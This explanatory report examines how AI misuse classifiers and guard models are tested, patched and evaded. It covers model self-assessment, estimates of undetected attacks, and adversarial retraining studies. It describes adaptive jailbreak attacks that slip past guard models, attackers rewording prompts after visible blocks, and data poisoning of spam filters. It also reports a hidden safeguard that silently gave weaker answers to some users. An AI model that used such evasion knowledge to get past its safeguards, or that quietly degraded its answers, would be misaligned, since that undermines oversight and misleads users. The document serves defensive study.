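Defenders can also find what a classifier misses by having another model read the same conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes a version of this in which Claude reviews its own conversations. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to report whether the request was potentially harmful, the type of harm, how urgently a person should look at it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

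On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

A 1% false-positive rate still produces many false alarms. Suppose the stronger classifier would flag 1,000 of a million conversations. Self-assessment flags 780 of these and about 10,000 others, so only 7% of its flags match the stronger classifier's. Anthropic deals with this by grouping the flags by organisation every day and sending accounts with several high-priority flags to its safety team, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！*, 2026). In one investigation, the company found that a single customer was responsible for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse.

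The same report explains why Anthropic runs self-assessment in the background instead of using it to block answers. As a live filter, it would have reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers who can see what triggers a block can keep rewording until something works.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a prompt that fools Claude into answering may also fool it into judging the conversation harmless. A small separate classifier understands less but isn't exposed to the trick in the same way. This is a serious objection, though models can sometimes recognise harm that they fail to refuse. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that Claude 3.7, a much older model, answered up to 30% of the requests it had correctly identified as harmful. Asking the model to assess the conversation after it answers could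 catch cases like these. O'Shei's suggestion to use self-assessment alongside checks that the model can't influence seems right.

Self-assessment catches 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier correctly flags as harmful, but its share of all harmful conversations is unknown. If there are 1,000 harmful conversations and the stronger classifier flags 800, self-assessment flags 624 of those. Nobody has measured how many of the other 200 it catches, so its true-positive rate could be anywhere from 62% to 82%. The lower end is more likely if the two models have similar blind spots, which they may, because Anthropic trained Claude for this task on assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. The stronger classifier can also flag harmless conversations, so some of self-assessment's apparent misses may be correct.

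Reviews of past traffic depend on a second judge in the same way. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's classifiers were missing from its contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. Testing the classifiers could not have revealed this, since the traffic never reached them. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check all of that traffic for harmful biological content, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts. After setting aside those from Anthropic's own teams and from deliberate test attacks, staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test attacks, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring to the extent that Sonnet 5 would have flagged any misuse.

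### Estimating the misses

A harmful text that passes every check looks to the operator like a harmless one, so a month with no known successful attacks could mean that attackers failed or that they succeeded without anyone noticing.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. Software engineers have long used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many bugs remain after two people have inspected the same program. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that the method requires counts of the bugs each inspector found alone and the bugs both found.

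Suppose one detector finds 80 harmful conversations, another finds 60, and 48 are on both lists. The first detector found 48 of the second one's 60, or 80%. If the two work independently, 80% is also a fair estimate of the share of all harmful conversations that the first one finds, so there are about 80/0.8 = 100 in total. The two lists together contain 92 different conversations, which leaves about eight that neither detector found. In general, if the detectors find *n*₁ and *n*₂ items and have *m* in common, the estimated total is

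$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

A variant that works better with small numbers adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 from the result. It gives almost the same answer, 99.8.

The estimate can be far too low if the detectors share blind spots. Suppose there are 200 harmful conversations, and 100 of them use a disguise that neither detector recognises. The detectors still find 80 and 60 of the other 100, with 48 in common. The estimate is still 100 in total, with eight missed, but the detectors actually missed 108, and the error can't be detected from the two lists alone.

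Raina and Gales's results suggest that the same inputs are often hard for different tools. If their four tools had succeeded independently on the BERT classifier, all four would have failed on only about 0.3% of the reviews. All four failed on 3.9%, thirteen times as many, because some reviews were hard for every tool.

False alarms cause the opposite error. If the second detector also flags 20 harmless conversations that the first correctly ignores, its list grows to 80 but the overlap stays at 48, and the estimated total rises from 100 to 133. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) works out a simple case in which one list is complete and correct. The estimate then equals the true total divided by the share of the other list that is correct. People therefore need to check the flags before the total is estimated. Both detectors also have to see the same texts.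 If the first blocks texts before the second can read them, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

Operators can test whether detectors fail together by planting known attacks. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* describes earlier experiments in which researchers planted 15 to 29 known defects in each of four documents to compare the estimates with the true numbers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring shared failures separately for each type of flaw, because two checkers can be independent on one type and make the same mistakes on another. For a text classifier, that would mean separate tests for, say, disguised spellings, unfamiliar languages and harmful advice in ordinary words. Planted attacks can't represent techniques that no defender has thought of, so the estimate is still least reliable for the exploits that matter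 most.

### What would settle the question

Lists of exploits that operators have fixed can't show how often operators found an exploit before attackers did. All six rounds that Sangfor describes in detail began after a threat had got past the deployed model, but this is expected from a process that starts with failures. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from cyberattacks to fraud. Anthropic selected the most notable cases, and it couldn't include misuse that it never detected.

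Publishing three dates for every serious exploit would be more informative: when someone first used it, when the operator detected it and when the operator released the patch. After discovering an exploit, the operator could search its old logs for earlier uses. If it keeps logs for only 30 days, it can't date a first use before then, so it should report the delay before detection in such cases as "at least 30 days", not 30.

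Operators could also report how many of the exploits attackers tried were already known from testing, including those that failed because a patch had closed them. If attackers tried 20 exploits in a year and testers had already reported 15 of them, testers would be finding most exploits before attackers tried them. If testers had reported only three, thousands of hours of testing without a universal jailbreak would be weak evidence about what attackers can find.

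## Does retraining on known exploits stop new ones?

When testers report an exploit, the usual patch is defensive retraining, which generally stops that exploit. How much it helps against unreported exploits depends mostly on what they have in common with the reported ones.

### Training against the worst version of a text

Ordinary training chooses a classifier's weights, θ, to make its average loss small. The loss *L* is a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. A defender who expects attacks has a harder problem, because the attacker will pick whichever version of a text the classifier judges worst. If *A*(*x*) is the set of versions of a text *x* that the attacker may use, and *y* is the correct label, the defender wants

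$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{x'\in A(x_i)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y_i\big)$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's search, and the outer minimum is the defender's response to it.

Every change to the weights can change which version of a text best fools the classifier, just as the spammer in the toy filter example switched to other office words after the patch. So the defender has to keep repeating the search during training.

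This search is harder for text than for images, because a word can't change by a tiny amount. Worse, nobody can define *A*(*x*) for the attacks that matter most. Changing one word can turn a threat into a joke, so someone has to check that each candidate is still harmful before the classifier trains on it.

Defensive retraining avoids the search by using a list *E*(*x*) of exploits that people have already collected. The list is only part of *A*(*x*), so

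$$\max_{x'\in E(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\;\le\;\max_{x'\in A(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)$$

A retrained classifier can have almost no loss on the known exploits and still fail badly on one outside the list. Robustness certificates avoid this problem by using an upper bound on the worst loss. The list also goes out of date after retraining, since testers found those exploits by attacking the old weights.

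### Rounds of human attack

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, tested how well retraining on known exploits works against people. They trained a BERT classifier to detect offensive comments, then asked online workers to write offensive messages that it would mark as safe. They retrained it on 1,000 successful messages, asked workers to fool the new version, and repeated the process. Each worker could earn up to five points and had two attempts at each point.

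Workers trying to fool the classifier averaged 4.56 points against the original version, 2.56 after one round of retraining and 1.6 after two. They wrote new messages and could see whether each attempt had worked, so retraining stopped some exploits that were not in the training data. Of the new messages that the original classifier missed, the classifier caught 59% after one round of retraining and 78% after two.

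A classifier retrained on successful attacks did better on later attacks than one retrained on ordinary offensive messages. Dinan and colleagues collected the ordinary messages by asking workers to write them without giving them a classifier to beat. A classifier retrained on 1,000 of these had an F1 score of 12.3 on messages from the third round of attack, none of which it had seen. A classifier retrained on 1,000 successful attacks from the first round scored 32.1 on the same unseen messages, which is still poor.

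The workers' average rose again, to 2.89, when they could reply to a conversation instead of writing a single message. The classifier received only the reply, so it could miss insults that depend on the conversation, such as "Reading the menu doesnt count" in response to someone who has just said they love to read. Retraining on such replies gave an F1 score of 59.0, or 66.4 when the classifier also received the conversation.

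Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, ran a larger version of the experiment on hate speech. In each of four rounds, twenty trained annotators wrote a total of about 10,000 hateful and harmless texts, trying to make the current classifier mislabel them. The researchers retrained the classifier after each round.

| Round | All texts misjudged | Hateful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
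|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

(The paper's text swaps the last two columns for rounds 1 and 4, but only this order agrees with the totals.)

After round 2, all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The annotators got hateful texts past the classifier slightly more often in rounds 3 and 4 than in round 2. They were becoming more skilled, so Vidgen and colleagues think the error rates understate how much the classifier improved. But part of the large drop in the error rate after round 1 may come from a change in method. From round 2 onwards, half of the texts were small edits of other texts, and annotators wrote these edits without seeing the classifier's answers.

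Testing on fixed sets of texts avoids the problem of attackers getting better. The next table gives F1 scores, averaged over the hateful and harmless categories, on test texts set aside from each round.

| Training data | Round 1 texts | Round 2 texts | Round 3 texts | Round 4 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Round 1 added | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
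| Round 2 added | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Round 3 added | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

Adding the first round's texts to the training data doubled the classifier's score on that round's test but didn't improve its score on round 4. The second round's texts helped much more with later attacks. In that round, the annotators started writing pairs, in which a minimal edit turns a hateful text into a harmless one or the reverse, for instance by changing the target from an ethnic group to "the local council". The two texts share most of their wording, so the classifier has to learn which differences matter. But half of the texts in rounds 3 and 4 also came from such edits, so the round 2 data may have helped partly because the later tests had the same format.

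### How much longer attackers need

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured directly how long attackers took. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to read three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, and to block the fourth if it described a character being injured. They then retrained it on almost 19,000 additional texts. People wrote some by hand, a language model paraphrased the ones that fooled the classifier, and people wrote others with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

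Retraining the classifier raised the average time to find an exploit from 20 minutes to 44 without the exploit-finding tool, and from 13 to 26 with it. At those rates, one person using the tool for an eight-hour day would find about 37 exploits in the original classifier and 18 in the retrained one. The remaining exploits also tended to be milder, implying injuries instead of describing them.

The ordinary test did not show this improvement, so an operator who relied on it would have concluded that retraining had achieved nothing. With thresholds that flagged about a quarter of harmless texts, the original and retrained classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 harmful ones.

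Doubling the effort needed to find each exploit helps an operator who wants to make attacks harder, but will disappoint one who hopes to eliminate them. The gain was also measured against familiar methods, because the people testing the final classifier used the same tool that had produced much of its training data.

### Jailbreaks further from the training data

Retraining can start from very few examples. *Rapid Response* (2024) describes using a language model to turn a few observed jailbreaks into many similar ones, then training a guard model on the results. This substantially reduced the success rate of jailbreaks like the observed ones and of others, but modestly increased refusals of harmless requests. Generating the extra examples was important for stopping new jailbreaks. Sangfor's loop later used the same idea.

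Lin, You and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect-Guard*, retrained Meta's Llama Guard 3 on 1,000 examples, each with a short explanation of the request's real purpose. The model's true-positive rate on harmful requests disguised as fiction, role-play or research rose from 51.3% to 92.1%. Half of the training examples came from the same collection as the test, so these disguises were not entirely new to the model.

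The explanations contributed less than the paper's title suggests. The model retrained with explanations caught about 150 more harmful requests than the original, but a version retrained without them missed only 29 of the requests that it caught. Another 78 harmful requests got past all three versions. Many concerned social stereotypes or private information, such as how to see who a partner is texting, and the training data had few examples of these harms. The model retrained with explanations also wrongly flagged 142 of the 945 harmless requests, at least three times as many as the original.

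In those tests, the attacks stayed the same after retraining. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, let the attacker respond to the defense. Their system, LADE, blocks a request if the probabilities a language model gives to the possible first tokens of its answer resemble those for known harmful requests. An operator can therefore patch LADE without retraining by adding new exploits to the set of known requests.

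LADE initially caught 42.0% of the prompts written by one automatic attack. After the researchers added examples that had got past it, LADE caught 93.5% of other prompts from the same attack. They then ran a new attack designed to beat the patched system, which reduced the share it caught from 96% to 48%. That was still twice the 24% that the unpatched system caught when tested the same way. The patch also raised the share of harmless requests wrongly flagged from 2.22% to 5.42%.

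### Searching again after every update

An operator can come closer to the min-max objective by generating new attacks each time the classifier changes. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3Guard-8B, a guard model from Alibaba. For each training request, an automated attacker tries up to 20 times to disguise the request so that the current guard model misjudges it. The guard model then trains on the successful disguise, or on the last attempt if none succeeds, and on the original request, with equal weight in the loss. The attacker also disguises harmless requests, as in Sangfor's loop.

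The guard model's average true-positive rate on nine collections of harmful requests rose by about ten points after 20 rounds of 500 examples each. Qi and colleagues also trained other versions with the same number of samples to find out where the gain came from.

| How the guard model trained | Average true-positive rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 84.7% |
| Fixed list of attacks | 89.6% |
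| New attacks on each version, from an attacker that never improves | 90.3% or 92.5%, depending on the attacker |
| New attacks on each version, from an attacker that keeps improving | 95.0% |

A fixed list, which is what ordinary defensive retraining uses, produced about half of the gain.

The researchers tested the guard model on whole families of attack that they had kept out of training. They grouped attacks by how they work rather than how they are worded, and wrote test prompts using 30 techniques from the excluded families. Early in training, 54% of these prompts got past the guard model, and by the end 26% did. When the attacker kept to its original 50 techniques, 49% still got through, so a wider variety of attacks seems to have mattered more than additional training.

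This is good evidence that retraining can stop some attacks of a new kind. But a quarter of the prompts still succeeded, even though nobody had adapted them to the guard model. Qi and colleagues also tested four language models that other teams had trained against their own automated attackers. At least 92% of attacks on each model succeeded, which suggests that resistance to one attacker may offer little protection against another.

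### Prompts in ordinary professional language

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models, including the original Qwen3Guard-8B, on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%, but it started much lower.

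Only ten of the new prompts were harmless, compared with a large share of the public ones. This difference does not explain the drop, because the published figures imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but at most 36% of the harmful new ones.

Most of the new prompts present a request as normal professional work. In one, someone claiming to work for a vendor asks how to get into the vendor database. The wording is ordinary, and the harm depends on who is asking and why. Some of the labels are debatable. Another prompt asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, a question many operators would want their models to answer. Part of the drop may reflect disagreement about what to block. Young also wrote the prompts, and may have favoured styles that seemed likely to succeed.

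Larger models did not reliably do better. The 2-billion-parameter version of Google's ShieldGemma classified 62.4% of all the prompts correctly, while the 9-billion-parameter version classified 54.7% correctly. But these tests compare finished products, so they cannot show whether a larger model would learn more from the same retraining.

### Why some patches carry over

The toy filter shows why the resemblance between exploits matters. Suppose the operator retrains it by gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights that reduce the loss. With the usual loss for this kind of filter, one step on an exploit labelled as spam adds the same amount to the weight of every word in it. The amount is η(1 − *p*), where η is the step size and *p* is the probability of spam that the filter gave the exploit. The score of any other text *x*′ therefore changes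 by

$$\Delta s(x')=\eta(1-p)\times(\text{number of words it shares with the exploit})$$

Suppose this amount is 0.3, and that "prize" and "claim" together weigh as much as "free" and "winner".

| Text | Words shared | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| free, winner, meeting, invoice (the exploit) | 4 | 2.7, passes | 3.9, blocked |
| free, winner, agenda, colleague (spam) | 2 | 2.8, passes | 3.4, blocked |
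| prize, claim, agenda, colleague (spam) | 0 | 2.8, passes | 2.8, passes |
| free, offer, meeting, invoice (legitimate) | 3 | 1.7, passes | 2.6, passes |

Retraining on the known exploit stops one of the two new ones, because that message uses the same sales pitch. It has no effect on the other, which uses a different pitch. The legitimate message shares more words with the known exploit than either new spam message does, so its spam score rises the most.

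A similar rule holds approximately for a small training step in a neural network:

$$\Delta s(x')\approx\eta(1-p)\;\nabla_\theta s(\hat x)\cdot\nabla_\theta s(x')$$

Here *x̂* is the exploit, and each gradient describes how a text's score depends on the network's weights. If the network processes two texts similarly, training on one can strongly affect the other's score, even if they have no words in common. For patching, an exploit has the same form as an earlier one if the classifier detects both by the same features.

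Sangfor's final guard model caught most prompts from reproduced jailbreak methods, even though patching it against other threats had hardly improved its detection of gambling. This is because the disguises used in jailbreaks leave features that recur whatever the request is about, while a new type of harm in ordinary language may share very few features with anything in the training data.

Variety in the training data helps, perhaps because it keeps the classifier from relying on a single disguise. If every harmful example is a role-play, the classifier can reduce its loss by blocking role-play. If the harmful examples use many disguises, and harmless requests use the same ones, the disguise no longer predicts the label, so the classifier is more likely to learn features related to the purpose of the request.

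### Contaminated tests and attackers who stand still

A classifier can score well after retraining because the test prompts were in its training data. Developers collect training data from the internet, where many benchmarks are public. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of the exploits it trained on and 60% of new ones. If 80% of a benchmark's prompts were in its training data, it will catch about 91% of the benchmark, and the operator may expect the same rate in use.

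Young suspects that something like this happened with Qwen3Guard, but notes that the unfamiliar style of the new prompts could also explain the drop. Qi and colleagues found that the same model caught 98.2% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a public benchmark. A model can therefore score well on a familiar benchmark and still do poorly on other prompts.

Training and test data can also overlap indirectly. The hate speech classifier's accuracy on a separate test, HateCheck, rose from 60% to 95% over the four rounds. But in round 2, Vidgen and colleagues had given their annotators a list of known weaknesses to exploit, and HateCheck tests for similar ones. They found only 21 texts in common, ignoring capital letters and punctuation, but counting matching texts misses different texts that use the same trick.

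The other common problem is that the test attacks were not adaptive. Lee and colleagues compared a standard automatic attack, designed only to make the language model answer, with a version also designed to get past the guard. They used 50 harmful prompts and gave the attacker full knowledge of each defence.

| Defence | Caught under the standard attack | Caught under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
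| Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 99.7% | 22% |
| LADE | 100% | 48% |

The three defences looked equally good against the standard attack, but the adaptive attacks revealed large differences that a fixed set of prompts would hide. The adaptive figures are close to a worst case, since most real attackers do not have a copy of the defence. *DARWIN* tested excluded attack families with fixed prompts, so its 26% success rate is probably lower than a determined attacker would achieve.

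### An experiment that would settle the question

An operator could compare three versions of a classifier: the original, one retrained on collected exploits, and one retrained on the same number of ordinary harmful texts. The third version would show how much of any gain came from more data. All three should have the same false-positive rate on live traffic, because a classifier that blocks more of everything is harder to evade.

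The attackers should be people who contributed nothing to the training data. The operator would assign them at random to the original or retrained version without telling them which, as Ziegler and colleagues did. They could use any method and would see what a real user sees. Half of them would get a list of the techniques covered by the retraining and be paid only for exploits that use other techniques. Without that rule, attackers who faced the retrained version would switch to unfamiliar techniques sooner, which could make it seem more vulnerable to those techniques than the original. Judges who did not know which version was attacked would decide whether each exploit was new.

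The main result would be the average time needed to find an unfamiliar exploit. If retraining increases this time about as much as it increases the time to find a familiar one, the patches also protect well against unfamiliar exploits. If it increases only the time to find familiar ones, the operator is just closing exploits one by one.

The necessary size of the experiment depends on how large an effect the operator wants to detect. If exploits turn up at random at a constant rate, an 80% chance of detecting an *r*-fold increase in average time, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about

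$$n=2\left(\frac{2.8}{\ln r}\right)^2$$

exploits for each version. To detect a doubling, that is 33. At the speeds Redwood's attackers reached with their tool, finding 33 exploits in each of two versions would take about 21 hours. Anthropic's bounty hunters found one serious exploit in 1,736 hours of work on its cheaper 2026 system, and at that rate, finding 33 would take more than 57,000 hours for a single version. For the strongest classifiers, the experiment would therefore have to count smaller successes, such as getting a single forbidden answer.

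## What a fix costs: blocked users, regressions and poisoned data

The patch that doubled LADE's resistance to an adaptive attack also more than doubled the share of harmless requests that LADE blocked. Retraining can also cause errors on inputs that the old classifier got right, and an operator who collects training examples from the public may collect some that an attacker planted.

### Ten more catches, 5,000 more blocks

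Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 0.1% are harmful. A patch raises the classifier's true-positive rate from 98% to 99% and its false-positive rate from 0.5% to 1%.

| Requests a day | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, caught | 980 | 990 |
| Harmful, missed | 20 | 10 |
| Harmless, blocked | 4,995 | 9,990 |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 16% | 9% |

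The patch halves the number of misses, but for each extra harmful request it catches, it blocks about 500 more harmless ones. Let *H* be the harm from one missed request, *C* the cost of wrongly blocking one, and π the share of requests that are harmful. The patch is worth having if

$$\frac{H}{C}>\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{\text{rise in false-positive rate}}{\text{rise in true-positive rate}}=999\times\frac{0.005}{0.01}\approx 500$$

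A spam filter would clearly fail this test, since losing a job offer to the spam folder is worse than seeing an advertisement. A classifier that guards against biological weapons might pass it by a wide margin. The result also depends on how common attacks are. If 1% of requests were harmful, *H* would have to be only about 50 times *C*, so a crude patch can be justified during a wave of attacks but not after it ends.

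### Fable 5's biology classifier

False alarms cluster around the subjects that a classifier guards. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test, suggests that people studying biology would be blocked far more often. The classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions, including all 15 in high-school biology, one of which was about natural selection in giraffes. It also blocked 11 of 15 virology questions, but none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Fifteen questions is a small sample, but if the true block rate for high-school biology were below about 82%, the chance of all 15 being blocked would be less than 5%.

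Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it thought the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. Refining the classifier first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

On August 7, Anthropic announced a narrower classifier. It had rewritten the constitution to spell out which harmless uses are exempt, consulted internal and external experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. People can now get more help with lab results, symptoms and coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

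Better rules and training data can reduce false alarms without letting more harm through, but Anthropic didn't say how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. It wrote only that the classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. The 85% drop in blocks doesn't show whether more harmful requests now get through. If 90 of every 100 earlier blocks were of harmless requests, all 85 blocks that disappeared could have been mistakes. If only 80 were, at least five of the 85 had stopped harmful requests. The first case is more likely, given how much the original classifier blocked, but the published figures don't rule out the second.

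Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, describes the improvement differently, as an 85% drop in how often the safeguards fire on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. That is a better measure of false alarms, though it leaves out research questions. The same release cut cybersecurity interventions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, by about 60% per session. Part of that reduction came from allowing Fable 5.1 to search for software vulnerabilities, which removes blocks without making the classifier more accurate.

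Even the meaning of "false positive" varies. The August announcement includes harmless requests that fall within the safety margin. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch and defines them as uses the classifier "is not intended to block", which seems to exclude requests within the margin.

False alarms also have a commercial cost. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users complained about harmless requests being blocked and sessions stopping mid-task. By Anthropic's own account, a new cybersecurity classifier made things worse for programmers in July. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such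 interventions.

### Why visible safeguards block more

Fable 5 also launched with a hidden safeguard. If someone asked for help developing advanced language models, the system could give a weaker answer without saying so. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the protests that followed when researchers noticed the policy in a 319-page safety document. Within days, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible.

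*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's statement, which gives a technical reason for originally hiding the safeguards: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Anthropic could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly, release it sooner and expect very few false positives. After the switch to visible safeguards, a spokesperson told Fortune that users might see more false positives.

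If attackers see a notice after every block, they know to keep rewording, so the operator needs a safety margin wide enough to catch the later versions too. When the system gives a weak answer without a notice, an attacker may assume the model can't do better and give up, so a narrow margin might be enough.

But hiding the safeguard also hides its mistakes. A user who gets a poor answer because of a false alarm won't know to report the false alarm, so the operator loses a source of corrections, and outsiders can't check a claim of "very few false positives". The safeguard may not stay hidden either, since an attacker can test the model on tasks of known difficulty and notice when the answers get worse.

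### Regressions

A patch can add errors even if the total number of errors falls. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) introduced a measure of this for image classifiers, the negative flip rate. It is the share of test inputs that the old model *f*<sub>old</sub> judged correctly and the new model *f*<sub>new</sub> gets wrong:

$$\text{NFR}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big(f_{\text{old}}(x_i)=y_i,\;f_{\text{new}}(x_i)\neq y_i\big)$$

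Here *N* is the number of inputs, *y*ᵢ is the correct label for input *x*ᵢ, and **1** equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. A positive flip is an old error that the new model corrects. The change in accuracy is the rate of positive flips minus the rate of negative flips, so accuracy can improve only slightly even when there are many flips of both kinds.

Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) measured negative flips in language classifiers in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* On one task, deciding whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, replacing BERT with a larger version raised accuracy from 90.76% to 91.11%, with a negative flip rate of 2.82%. On the roughly 40,000 test pairs, the new model therefore corrected about 1,270 errors and made about 1,130 new ones. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) suggests dividing the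 negative flip rate by the new model's error rate to get the share of its errors that the old model would have avoided, which is 32% here.

When Xie and colleagues trained the same BERT model again on the same data from a different random starting point, between 2.3% and 4.2% of answers changed from right to wrong on the four tasks they highlight. An accurate guard model would have fewer of these negative flips, because the negative flip rate can't exceed the new model's error rate. But at a million requests a day, a rate of 0.1% still means 1,000 new mistakes daily.

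Operators can keep the old training data, as Sangfor does. This guards against forgetting, but *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that training on old and new data together still produces many negative flips. It proposes blending the weights of the old and new models. Keeping data can also conflict with promises to delete it, such as Anthropic's 30-day limit.

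Another remedy is to train the new model to agree with the old one. The training loss gets an extra term, which grows as the new model's probabilities move away from the old model's:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L\big(f_{\text{new}}(x),y\big)+\alpha\sum_c p_{\text{old}}(c\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}(c\mid x)}{p_{\text{new}}(c\mid x)}$$

The sum runs over the categories *c*, and α sets how much agreement matters. Suppose the old filter gave a harmless email a 10% probability of being spam. If the new filter gives it 15%, the sum is about 0.01, but at 60% it is 0.55. Xie and colleagues applied the penalty only to examples where the new model made a negative flip. A security patch needs this restriction, because a new classifier that matched the old one's output on the exploit would let it through again.

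They also tried a majority vote among five new models, which evens out their individual quirks. The table gives averages over seven tasks. The old model's accuracy was 84.6%.

| Update | Accuracy | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same size, ordinary training | 84.1% | 4.3% |
| Same size, trained to agree with the old model | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| Same size, five models voting | 85.4% | 1.9% |
| Larger model, ordinary training | 86.1% | 4.6% |
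| Larger model, trained to agree with the old model | 87.3% | 2.9% |
| Larger model, five models voting | 86.7% | 3.6% |

Voting helps most when the old and new models are alike, but it takes about five times as much computing per text. Training for agreement adds no computing per text, but its average gain comes largely from tasks with little data. On the three tasks with the most training data, it cut negative flips by only about 7% for the larger model and slightly increased them for the model of the same size. Xie and colleagues consider both methods "far from reaching regression-free".

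Operators therefore still need regression suites, collections of test texts that they rerun before every release. When Xie and colleagues tested specific skills, such as recognising synonyms, a model tended to pass or fail nearly all the examples of a skill. A suite would thus need only a few examples of each skill to reveal most failures, but it would miss failures in any skill it omits. In one comparison, training for agreement eliminated regressions on synonyms but raised those on another kind of paraphrase from 12.5% to 99.9%.

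It is hard to know in advance which texts to include in a regression test suite. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) finds that no single signal reliably predicts which inputs a new language model will get wrong. A fixed set of texts can also miss a loss of robustness. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that an update can make the model vulnerable on inputs where its predecessor withstood attack, so the operator has to rerun the attacks as well as the old examples.

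Small test suites are also poor at detecting extra false alarms. The patch in the opening example would raise the expected number of false alarms from 50 to 100 in a suite of 10,000 harmless texts, but only from one to two in a suite of 200, which could easily be chance. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, recommends a "dark launch", in which the new classifier runs on live traffic alongside the old one without affecting users. The operator then needs to read only a sample of the requests on which the two disagree.

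### Teaching a filter the wrong lesson

An attacker who can get texts into the training data can change the classifier itself. Suppose an operator trains a naive Bayes spam filter on 5,000 spam emails and 5,000 legitimate ones, and a company's name appears in one of the spam emails and ten of the legitimate ones. The name's weight is log(0.0002/0.002), or −2.3. A rival then sends 49 spam emails that mention the company, and the operator adds them to the training data, correctly labeled as spam. After retraining, the name appears in 50 of 5,049 spam emails and its weight is +1.6, so the filter is more likely to mark real mail from the company as spam. The planted emails make up less than 0.5% of the data.

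Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested such attacks in 2008 on SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation retrained it regularly, perhaps every week, on all its incoming mail. About 100 attack emails in a training set of 10,000 (1%) made the filter misjudge so much legitimate mail that most users would have been better off without it. The attack took more effort than that percentage suggests, because the emails were enormous. In one version, they made up 2% of the messages but contained over six times as many words as all the original mail. In a more targeted attack, an attacker who knew enough about one particular email could keep it out of the inbox 90% of the time.

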